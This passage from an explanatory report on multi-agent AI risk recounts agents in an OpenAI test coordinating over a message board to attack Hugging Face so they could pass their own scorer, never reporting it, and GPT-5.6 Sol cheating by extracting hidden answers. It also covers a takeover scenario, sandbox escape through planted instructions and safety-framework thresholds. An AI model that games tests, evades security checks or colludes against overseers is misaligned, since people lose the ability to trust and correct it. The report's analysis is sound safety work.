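Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined the attack because they thought it would help them pass their own test. The investigators also emphasise the agents' willingness to help their peers, and the volunteers who risked their own tasks are evidence of this. But far fewer agents joined because they wanted to help than because they were interested in the scorer.

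Between three and six agents considered telling a person about the cheating or the attack, but none did. Some decided it wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to tell anyone because no user was present, and they didn't look for a way. A better way to report problems might have helped these few agents, but almost none of the 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed show an agent considering whether to tell anyone.

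Training may be part of the explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and nearly all the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the research model was trained while agents were using the earlier message board and had unintended access to the internet. If using the board helped agents complete training tasks, training would have rewarded it. Nobody outside the company has tested this explanation. If it is correct, the incident is weaker evidence about models in general, but it also means that a developer can create this propensity without noticing.

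The test conditions mattered too. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products to measure the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI's products use. Some safeguards remained. As far as the investigators know, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train without refusals. Security monitoring also raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

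### Competing readings

Some observers blame OpenAI's response to those alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses gaps in monitoring and governance.

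OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, conceding in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's article on the technical report, *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

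The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June and found out what the board was for, they could probably have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have been inclined to use such a board the next time they found one. If the model had had better inclinations, the slow response would have done much less harm.

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, gave the most alarming interpretation. Six months earlier, publicly known cases of this kind typically involved one agent that edited a test or found an answer file. Compared with those cases, she wrote, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover beginning inside an AI company. She expected that within six months agents would be able to run a hidden, lasting operation on their developer's own computers. If nobody found it, she argued, newer models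 could join the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed these models more and more of its work.

"Halfway" is an impression that nobody can measure, and the incident supports some steps of this argument better than others. The agents cooperated in large numbers, kept a project alive after its founder had passed it on, and worked against the process meant to judge them. But there is little evidence of the long-term concealment that Cotra's scenario needs. The agents frequently tried to evade automatic security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and then only weakly. Their goal also remained narrow, since most of them wanted to pass a hacking test. Cotra grants that they were not trying hard to be secretive, but she thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators. No experiment has yet shown whether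 she is right.

### What the investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, one of which it had added. They could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their remit also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which reached a more serious stage on 19 July.

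OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their edits, but they stand by their conclusions.

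Their evidence about what the agents did is fairly complete. On the second visit, they found that their roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. To test the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents in the set. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the explanations of why the agents acted as they did.

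Those explanations relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. Sol made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators warn that it may have made the agents seem less deceptive, or better coordinated, than they were. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

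The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier said a deeper investigation would require outside researchers to run the models involved in similar situations and search their training data for similar behaviour. The researchers could then give the research model tasks that it can solve, leave a message board within its reach, and count how many agents join. The investigators never had the chance to run this model, which OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

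## Access and rules: what the environment lets agents do

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials that people had left exposed and a software store where any of them could leave notes. The same agents might have done little harm if the store had been locked and no credentials had been exposed. The danger in a computational ecology may therefore depend less on the agents' abilities than on what their environment permits.

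Miller and Drexler argued for an optimistic form of this view in *Comparative Ecology*: if a system itself enforces ownership, identity and money, programs can't steal, and competition rewards the ones that offer something useful. *Markets and Computation* notes that a computer system can make some rules impossible to break, whereas a human legal system can only penalise people who break them.

### Rules that no program can break

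The most important of these rules is encapsulation. Each program keeps its data in a space that other programs can't read or alter, and they can affect the program only by sending it messages. A program can grant another the right to contact it, but no program can seize that right. Computing time works the same way. Each program pays for what it uses and can sell what it doesn't need.

Tierra enforced encapsulation only partly, since its programs could run one another's code. Under full encapsulation, a parasite would have had to request the copying from its neighbour, which could have charged for it.

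Money and names need a different technique, because a program can copy any string of digits. Miller and Drexler proposed public-key cryptography, which lets the holder of a secret key produce a signature that anyone can check but nobody else can produce. Only the mint can then issue valid currency, and only the owner of a trademark can attach it to goods. They wrote that stealing would be as impossible for programs in such a market as faster-than-light travel is for people.

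In nature, by contrast, an animal can take what it needs by force. Predators develop better teeth and prey develop better armour, and both use a lot of resources doing so. Trees grow tall wooden trunks largely because their neighbours would otherwise take the light. Where force is impossible, a program can get another's goods only by offering something in return. Miller and Drexler therefore expected the lasting strategy in a market to be "productive and wary", meaning that programs would make what others want and watch for cheats.

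### How the rules decide which strategies last

Axelrod's tournament shows how much the rules matter. Some entries used elaborate models of their opponents, but both rounds were won by TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

This success depended on long games, which averaged 200 moves. Suppose a population contains only TIT FOR TAT and a program that always defects, and that each pair plays m moves. With Axelrod's points, two TIT FOR TATs earn 3m each and two defectors earn m each. When the two kinds meet, the defector gets 5 points on the first move and 1 on each later move, or m + 4 in total, while TIT FOR TAT gets m − 1. If a share p of the population plays TIT FOR TAT, it earns more on average than the defectors when

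3mp + (m − 1)(1 − p) > (m + 4)p + m(1 − p)

which simplifies to p(2m − 3) > 1. With 200 moves, TIT FOR TAT prospers if it makes up more than one program in 397. With five moves it has to exceed one in seven, and in games of one or two moves it can't win at all.

Forged identities have the same effect as very short games. If a defector can take a new name after every move, TIT FOR TAT treats it as a stranger each time, cooperates and scores nothing. The defector gets 5 points per move for the whole tournament without becoming any more capable.

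The rules for allocating resources matter just as much. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat, consisted of rules of thumb that created and rated one another, and those with higher ratings received more processor time. One rule of thumb reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever the others rated highly. Lenat dealt with this kind of exploit partly by protecting some of the rating rules from change, which also stopped those rules from improving.

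Miller and Drexler's alternative was a currency that programs can pass on but can't create. Suppose three programs hold 100 tokens each, pay 5 tokens a round for processor time, and do nothing but praise and pay one another. Together they start with 300 tokens and lose 15 a round, however they divide the money. The system doesn't need to judge whether they are useful, because they go broke after 20 rounds unless an outsider buys something from them.

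Miller and Drexler acknowledged that such simple rules have limits. A system can block theft without understanding the programs in it, but to block fraud it would have to understand every promise one program might make to another. Monopolies and slumps are similarly hard to recognise. They also foresaw that if each program had a vote, someone would create vast numbers of programs just to vote.

They were more hopeful about shared resources, because a system can charge for every unit of processor time, memory and bandwidth. In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents made about 20,500 requests per accepted job. A fee of a tenth of a cent per request would have raised the cost of each accepted job to about $20 and given the agents a good reason to send requests less often.

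### One purchase in a sandbox market

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language-model agents. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. People may build such an economy deliberately, or it may emerge by itself. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the outside world, and the reverse. A completely sealed economy would protect outsiders from crashes and fraud, but it would be useless because nobody could bring its results out. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people change course, a vast and probably permeable economy will emerge by accident.

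In the later paper that set out the patchwork hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues list the parts a safer market would need. To see how these parts could work together, suppose a firm's agent wants an analysis of a competitor's revenue and hires an analyst agent for 40 tokens (an invented price).

1. Before the analyst can trade, its owner registers the agent's public key and the owner's own legal identity in a central directory. The agent also registers as a data analyst, and this role determines which tools and databases it can use.
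2. The buyer checks the analyst's reputation and offers it a smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. The terms include the price, a limit on computing time and a list of forbidden data.
3. The analyst deposits a bond of 100 tokens, which it will lose if it behaves maliciously or negligently.
4. The analyst fetches company filings through an approved gateway instead of the open web, and a filter removes text that could contain hidden instructions.
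5. The analyst delivers its work. An ordinary program can't tell a good analysis from a bad one, so an AI judge compares the work with the contract and returns a pass or a fail. A pass releases the payment and the bond. A fail blocks the payment and alerts an overseer, who decides what happens to the bond.
6. A ledger records every step. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who checks the ledger can detect a change to an old entry.
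7. If the buyer wants to use the analysis outside the market, for example to trade shares, a person has to approve the trade.

Automatic circuit breakers monitor the market continuously. If transactions between agents suddenly become much more frequent, the breakers can raise the cost of each transaction, slow down particular agents or pause the whole market.

The bond can make cheating unprofitable even if the judge is unreliable. Suppose honest work costs the analyst 30 tokens in computing time, leaving a profit of 10, while faking an analysis costs nothing. If the market catches a fake and takes the bond with probability q, cheating earns 40(1 − q) − 100q on average. Honest work earns more once q exceeds about 21%. Without the bond, q would have to exceed 75%.

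The bond works only if the agent cares enough about tokens. Suppose the analyst took the job to reach a file in the buyer's database, and the file is worth 1,000 tokens to it. It would gain from taking the file even if the market always caught it. A bond of this size can't deter that agent, so the market has to keep the file out of its reach. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own tasks to get information for the group, so some agents may not respond to a penalty on their own account.

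Tomašev and colleagues call the conflict between safety and usefulness the leakage problem. Any channel that lets the market do something valuable could also let a dangerous capability out. They doubt that human approval is enough, because a capable agent might manipulate the reviewer, and a market that waits for people may be too slow to compete. The AI judge also needs protection, because a seller could hide instructions to the judge in the work it delivers. Much of the newer design depends on judgement by human or AI reviewers, which encapsulation does not need.

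### Gaps between the rule and the software

Even a simple rule constrains an agent only if the software enforces it as its author intended. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed breaches of real organisations during misconfigured tests. In such a test, the software applies different rules from the ones the staff intended, and only the software's rules limit the agent. Companies with this much expertise can't always keep a test closed, so an ordinary firm should not assume that its sandbox is secure.

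A gap can also do harm without any attack. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Because the seller belongs to another organisation, the company can't simply cancel the purchase and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

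An agent can also leave the area where the rules apply. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape, where the substrate is the shared medium through which agents interact. In a demonstration they cite, the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an agent give itself a new chat connection. The agent then answered messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram, where its owner's safeguards did not apply.

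The harm from a gap depends on what the agents can do with it. An accidental internet connection would have made no difference to the Q-learning programs that learned to collude, because they could only choose a price. A language-model agent with a command line can discover the connection, work out where it leads and write a program to use it. The misconfigured tests therefore don't show that access matters more than ability, since the agents needed skill as well as an opening to break into an organisation.

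Models can also behave very differently with the same access. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the environment made conflict over the shared server possible. Opus 4.6 agents usually failed to make peace, while Mythos 5 agents nearly always agreed on a truce.

Owners can use capable agents to look for gaps before an attacker does. Reid and colleagues recommend containment tests, in which testers play the role of the agent's model and try to break out of its limits. These tests can reveal a gap, but a failed attempt doesn't prove there is none, and a newer model may find a route the testers missed.

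### Harm without a broken rule

Some failures would remain even if every gap were closed, because they arise from how agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people would want them to compete.

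They also identify seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, agency that emerges in the group, and security weaknesses specific to groups. Several of these can cause harm even if every agent seems safe when tested alone.

A harmless difference between two agents can become a costly mistake when they interact in a network. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 coffees for delivery on 03-07-2026. It means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent has read the form correctly by its own firm's conventions. They also cite a study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. Another study examined a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the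 strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Incentives can work against the public even when nobody gives an improper instruction. Reid and colleagues report research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36%, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. The software did not use language models, but the finding suggests that the collusion Calvano and colleagues produced in simulation can occur in a real market. Sellers profit from such collusion, so they have little reason to look for it or stop it.

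Selection can favour unsafe agents even if nobody prefers them. If safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and customers can't tell that it is safer, an agent that skips the checks gets the work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers can observe and are willing to pay for. Miller and Drexler pointed out earlier that this kind of selection doesn't depend on motives. Profitable businesses come to dominate a market whether or not the people in them care about profit.

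A rule meant to calm a market can make it less stable. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller. The seller responds by raising its price, and the agents all switch again. One remedy they list is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase, to damp such cycles and give people time to respond. In the two-server model, however, such a delay increases τ, the age of the information behind each action, and can start these swings.

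With α = 1 and β = 2, a market whose information is 0.5 time units old is stable. A compulsory delay of 1 time unit raises the information's age to 1.5, above the threshold of about 1.21, and the market begins to oscillate. Halving how often each agent reconsiders would double the threshold to about 2.4 and keep the market stable even with the delay. One advantage of the delay is that the swings it causes are slow enough for people to notice and interrupt.

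### When agents cross organisational boundaries

The ability to fix these problems depends on who controls the agents involved. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the narrowest governance that covers all the interacting agents. Risks accumulate from tier to tier, so an open environment has the risks of the other two as well as its own.

| Tier | Who can set and enforce rules | Examples of risks that become important |
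|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation, for the whole system | Errors that spread between agents, false consensus |
| Several organisations share an agreed framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them | Collusion, deceptive bargaining, exhausted shared resources |
| Open environment | Each organisation for its own agents, and nobody for the whole | Fake identities, capture of shared services, copies that nobody can shut down |

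Suppose a company's chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose and leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent guesses and buys a flight from the wrong city. The company can prevent this by making the chatbot fill in a form, so that an empty field prompts a question. A form is not enough between different companies, because they also have to agree on what each field means. In an open environment, an agent may not know whether a seller exists, and nobody has the authority to make all sellers use the same form.

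Reputation can substitute for authority, but only if one owner can't pose as many. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If those owners controlled all the accounts, each had about 88 on average. An agent that judges a seller by the number of favourable reviews could easily mistake one owner's accounts for many independent reviewers. Another study of Moltbook found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents to read.

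Agents are also beginning to build the environment that other agents use. In work cited by Reid and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute examined tools that agents can connect to through a common protocol. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent in such an environment may depend on rules and tools that no person has reviewed.

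In interviews conducted up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and that agents dealing with the public usually had narrow jobs and strict limits. They add that nobody has yet observed agents taking over shared infrastructure at scale. The evidence for their third tier therefore consists mainly of experiments, attacks on particular platforms and theory.

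Reid and colleagues state that an organisation's deployment decisions determine which tier it enters, whatever its agents can do. Their own examples show that an organisation can also enter a tier by accident. A customer-service agent built to talk to people enters a more open setting as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. Zenity Labs' demonstration changed an agent's setting without its owner's knowledge. *Virtual Agent Economies* likewise describes permeability as a collective property that no single participant controls.

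Danger therefore depends on ability and access together, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a single agent. A level of ability that is safe in a closed system may not be safe in an open one. An agent that cheats its trading partners in a sealed market takes only tokens from them. If the operator later lets agents exchange those tokens for dollars, the same conduct becomes real fraud, although the agent has not changed. The danger can also grow when the operator leaves the market unchanged but installs a stronger model, which may find a way out that its predecessor missed.

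## How researchers set and test thresholds

AI developers have to decide whether to train a model further, or release it, before they know everything it can do. The largest developers write down thresholds in advance, test models against them, and attach rules to each one. Nearly all of these thresholds describe a single model, but the danger in a computational ecosystem also depends on the number of agents and what they pass to each other.

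### From a route to harm to a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the usual procedure. Staff describe a route to severe harm, called a threat model, and work out which abilities a model would need to make it possible. They build tests for those abilities, choose the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious, and decide what the company must do when a model reaches that level.

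One feared scenario is an agent that earns or steals money, rents servers and runs copies of itself that people struggle to shut down. RepliBench separately tests the abilities the agent would need, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. A developer could set the threshold at the point where the number of copies starts to grow. But that point depends on server prices and how vigilant banks are, as well as on the model, so an old model could cross the threshold because hardware became cheaper.

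OpenAI has not taken self-replication through the whole procedure. The framework lists it as a research category, for risks that staff can't yet describe or measure well enough. To become a tracked category, with levels and compulsory safeguards, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Staff can measure the ability.
- The harm would amount to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
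- Nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Risks from a computational ecology are hard to fit to the second and last of these criteria. Tests for groups of agents are much less developed than tests for single models. The last criterion also excludes harm that builds up slowly and can still be put right. If pricing agents learned to collude in a hundred markets over several years, customers might lose a lot of money, but regulators could step in at any point. It makes sense to leave such cases out of a document about catastrophes, but a gradual danger may then have no threshold.

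Each tracked category can have two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level.

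### One threshold from each company

A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without help, discover and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model also crosses the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

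The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers systems able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work" of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) quote a threshold from Google DeepMind's 2025 framework. A model reaches this threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past.

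All three companies fear that AI will speed up AI research until people can no longer keep AI safe, but they set the threshold differently.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | What has to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, Critical level | A superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024, lasting several months | "The model" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Progress twice as fast as expected, plausibly because of automation, or models that could replace all its researchers | "Our models" |
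| Google DeepMind, 2025, first level | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | A model in use |

A company could pass Anthropic's level, twice the normal rate of progress, long before it reached OpenAI's, five times the normal rate, because the gains compound. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which better hardware and better methods together multiply effective computing power by 9. At twice that rate, a year would multiply it by 81 (9²). At five times, a year would multiply it by about 59,000 (9⁵).

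None of these thresholds is defined for a group of interacting agents. Anthropic's comes closest, because its models would also cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. No single running copy could do that, so the threshold implicitly covers a large workforce of copies. But it concerns only how much research the copies could do, not how many there are or how they are connected, and it would miss a group that was mediocre at research but good at breaking into companies.

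Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they also have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could push its own model over this threshold without retraining it, by connecting the model to more of the company's systems.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers for loss of control, which also describe a single model. A model in the top tier does better than leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. A group of agents could keep a forbidden project going for days, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did, without any member reaching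 the top tier.

### Disagreement about abilities and levels

Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the literature on loss of control and found no clear consensus on which abilities it would require. Even when researchers agree on an ability, they disagree about its parts. For example, many include autonomous replication but dispute whether an agent would have to copy itself or could do enough harm from one machine. Stix and colleagues also could not find a precise level at which any ability becomes a realistic threat.

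They also point out that companies usually set a separate threshold for each ability, although loss of control would probably require several abilities at once. Suppose a route to harm needs both planning and persuasion, and a company sets a threshold of 50% success for each. A model that succeeds 45% of the time at each crosses neither threshold but completes the route about 20% of the time, if the two are independent. The company would instead restrict a model that succeeds 90% of the time at planning and 5% at persuasion, because it crosses one threshold, even though it is less dangerous and completes the route less than 5% of the time.

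Because of these gaps, Stix and colleagues recommend acting on what people can control now: where an organisation uses a system, which tools it provides, and what it permits the system to do with them. In their example, a system that transcribes old military documents poses a different risk from one that helps to choose targets, even though the military uses both. They acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful and that a future system might talk people into lifting them. In an ecology, another agent might supply what a restricted agent lacks, so an organisation would have to assess the permissions of all connected agents together.

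The wording of a threshold can cause disputes too. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Outside experts claimed in February that the company had failed to add the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

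Each side can find support in the framework. OpenAI uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy when it describes the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside that description contains no such condition. Long-range autonomy is also only a research category, so OpenAI had made a required safeguard depend on an ability it had set no level for. The Hugging Face attack made the argument harder to defend for later models because, as Fortune notes, the agents reportedly worked on their own for days.

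OpenAI states in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its tests of Astra, then unreleased, could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It cited this result and the Hugging Face attack in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training.

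According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was at the same time rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. Thresholds matter most at this point. A company that revises its rules then may have learned which safeguards work, or it may be loosening them so it can release a model. Outsiders can't tell which unless they see the reasons for each change.

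Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels of protection. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that a model is safe, because it can't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and suggests that third parties should judge the arguments.

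### Clean test runs and large populations

Suppose an agent fails a dangerous task in all ten of its test runs. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)^10. The probability falls to 5% when p is about 26%, so ten clean runs can't exclude, at the usual 95% confidence, an agent that succeeds one time in four. After n clean runs, the highest rate that a tester can't exclude is

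p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n when n is large. It takes about 300 clean runs to bound the rate at 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it at 0.1%.

Even if each agent rarely succeeds, at least one success can be nearly certain across a large population. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that none succeeds is about 1 in 23,000. The table shows the worst case that remains possible after different numbers of clean runs.

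| Clean runs | Highest success rate per agent | Chance that at least one of 1,000 agents succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Practically 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

The last column is 1 − 0.05^(N/n), where N is the number of agents. To keep the worst case at 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean runs for every agent that will be in use. No company could do this for millions of agents on a task that takes hours. It would have to show safety some other way, such as with a barrier that no agent can pass or a monitor that catches successes before they do harm.

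The calculation changes if the agents are alike. Suppose they all run the same model, which has learned a trick that works in 1% of situations, so every agent succeeds in those and none succeeds in the rest. Each agent's average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents in the same situation succeeds is now only 1%. When that happens, all 1,000 succeed, whereas about ten would if they were independent. A defender who could handle ten break-ins might be unable to handle 1,000.

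Similarity also makes tests less informative. If the situation decides the outcome, a tester who runs an agent 100 times in each of 30 scenarios learns no more than from 30 runs. If the agent never succeeds in those 3,000 runs, it could still succeed in up to 9.5% of situations, compared with 0.1% if the runs were independent. Real models fall between these extremes, as GPT-5 did on METR's mid-length tasks. Adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding repetitions, but neither helps much if the agents behaved well because they recognised a test.

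The agents discussed so far in this section worked alone. In the earlier example, an attack needed three discoveries, and each agent had a 1% chance of making each one. A group of 1,200 agents that shared their results was almost certain to have all three, but a lone agent would make all three only about once in a million attempts. A tester who ran a lone agent 3,000 times would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no successful attack and might well conclude that the model was safe.

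Testing the steps separately would be much more informative. In 300 runs on one step, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and could then ask what would happen if agents pooled their discoveries. This works only for routes the tester has thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face learned how the scorer worked by having volunteers end their own runs, a step that a single-agent test would be unlikely to include.

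### When the score itself is in doubt

The calculation also assumes that the tester can tell a success from a failure. METR (2026) had trouble doing so in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

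METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between these figures equals about a year and a half of progress. METR also tried discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, of which METR has few. The estimate became 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, whose upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

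The right way to score the cheating depends on the purpose. An employer who wants working software should count it as failure. Someone who worries about agents that escape restrictions has reason to count it as evidence of ability, because finding a hole in a test environment resembles finding one in a sandbox. But 270 hours would still be the wrong figure for that purpose, because it measures the length of the tasks Sol avoided doing. A cheat that takes ten minutes doesn't show that an agent can keep a plan going for weeks.

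METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The test METR had started could not have settled that question, though the conclusion may well be correct. METR says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, but also says it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request.

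METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected Sol's cheating and its attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would catch more serious misalignment. About two weeks later, agents in one of OpenAI's tests, some of them running Sol, began to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI was slow to notice. Catching one kind of misbehaviour was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would catch another in time. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

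In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The ability to do so was a threshold in its policy at the time. Anthropic admitted that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

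Safety benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, lower than the average of 0.25 for four random rankings. The benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so they need not agree. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests may still be easy to trick with hidden instructions. But a company could make its model look safe or unsafe by choosing which benchmark to use.

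### Tests and indicators for groups

The same survey states that hazards such as collusion and cascading errors "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations", which is slightly too strong. For instance, Agrawal and colleagues proved that when agents' actions simply add up, a group is corrigible if and only if each member is. But testers seldom know in advance whether a real group is such a case, so they have to run the group to find out.

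OpenAI tests containment with teams of its strongest models, which continually try to reach the live internet, break out of their sandboxes, or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Testing for contact between agents would have been useful for the software store that became a message board. These exercises show whether a particular barrier holds against a particular team, but a stronger model or a larger team might still get through. They also don't establish a level at which a group becomes dangerous.

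Researchers could base a threshold for groups on the definition of collective capability. They would give a group and a single agent the same total budget, as Kim and colleagues did, and repeat the comparison with 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents. If the group's advantage grew slowly and then jumped, the size at which it jumped could serve as the threshold for adding safeguards. They would need to repeat the series whenever someone changed the model, the orchestrator or the way agents exchange messages, since any of these changes might cause a jump at a smaller size.

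Such tests are expensive because each run of the whole group counts as only one observation. If a 1,000-agent group fails in all ten runs, the test has used 10,000 agents, yet the group could still succeed 26% of the time. To show that its success rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 group runs without a success, or three million agent runs. Testers also can't assume that the largest group they try is large enough. Anthropic's biggest groups in the game-building experiment had 80 agents, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

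Measuring properties of a population that is already running may take fewer resources. Geist, Meyer and colleagues propose this kind of approach in *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026) and derive three risk indicators from theoretical ecology's models of populations and ecosystems. Some older results from theoretical ecology, which may not match their three indicators, show how an ecological measure can serve as a threshold.

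The simplest is the reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies that one copy produces before it stops running. If each copy produces b new copies a day and defenders shut down a fraction δ of all copies each day, then

R = b/δ

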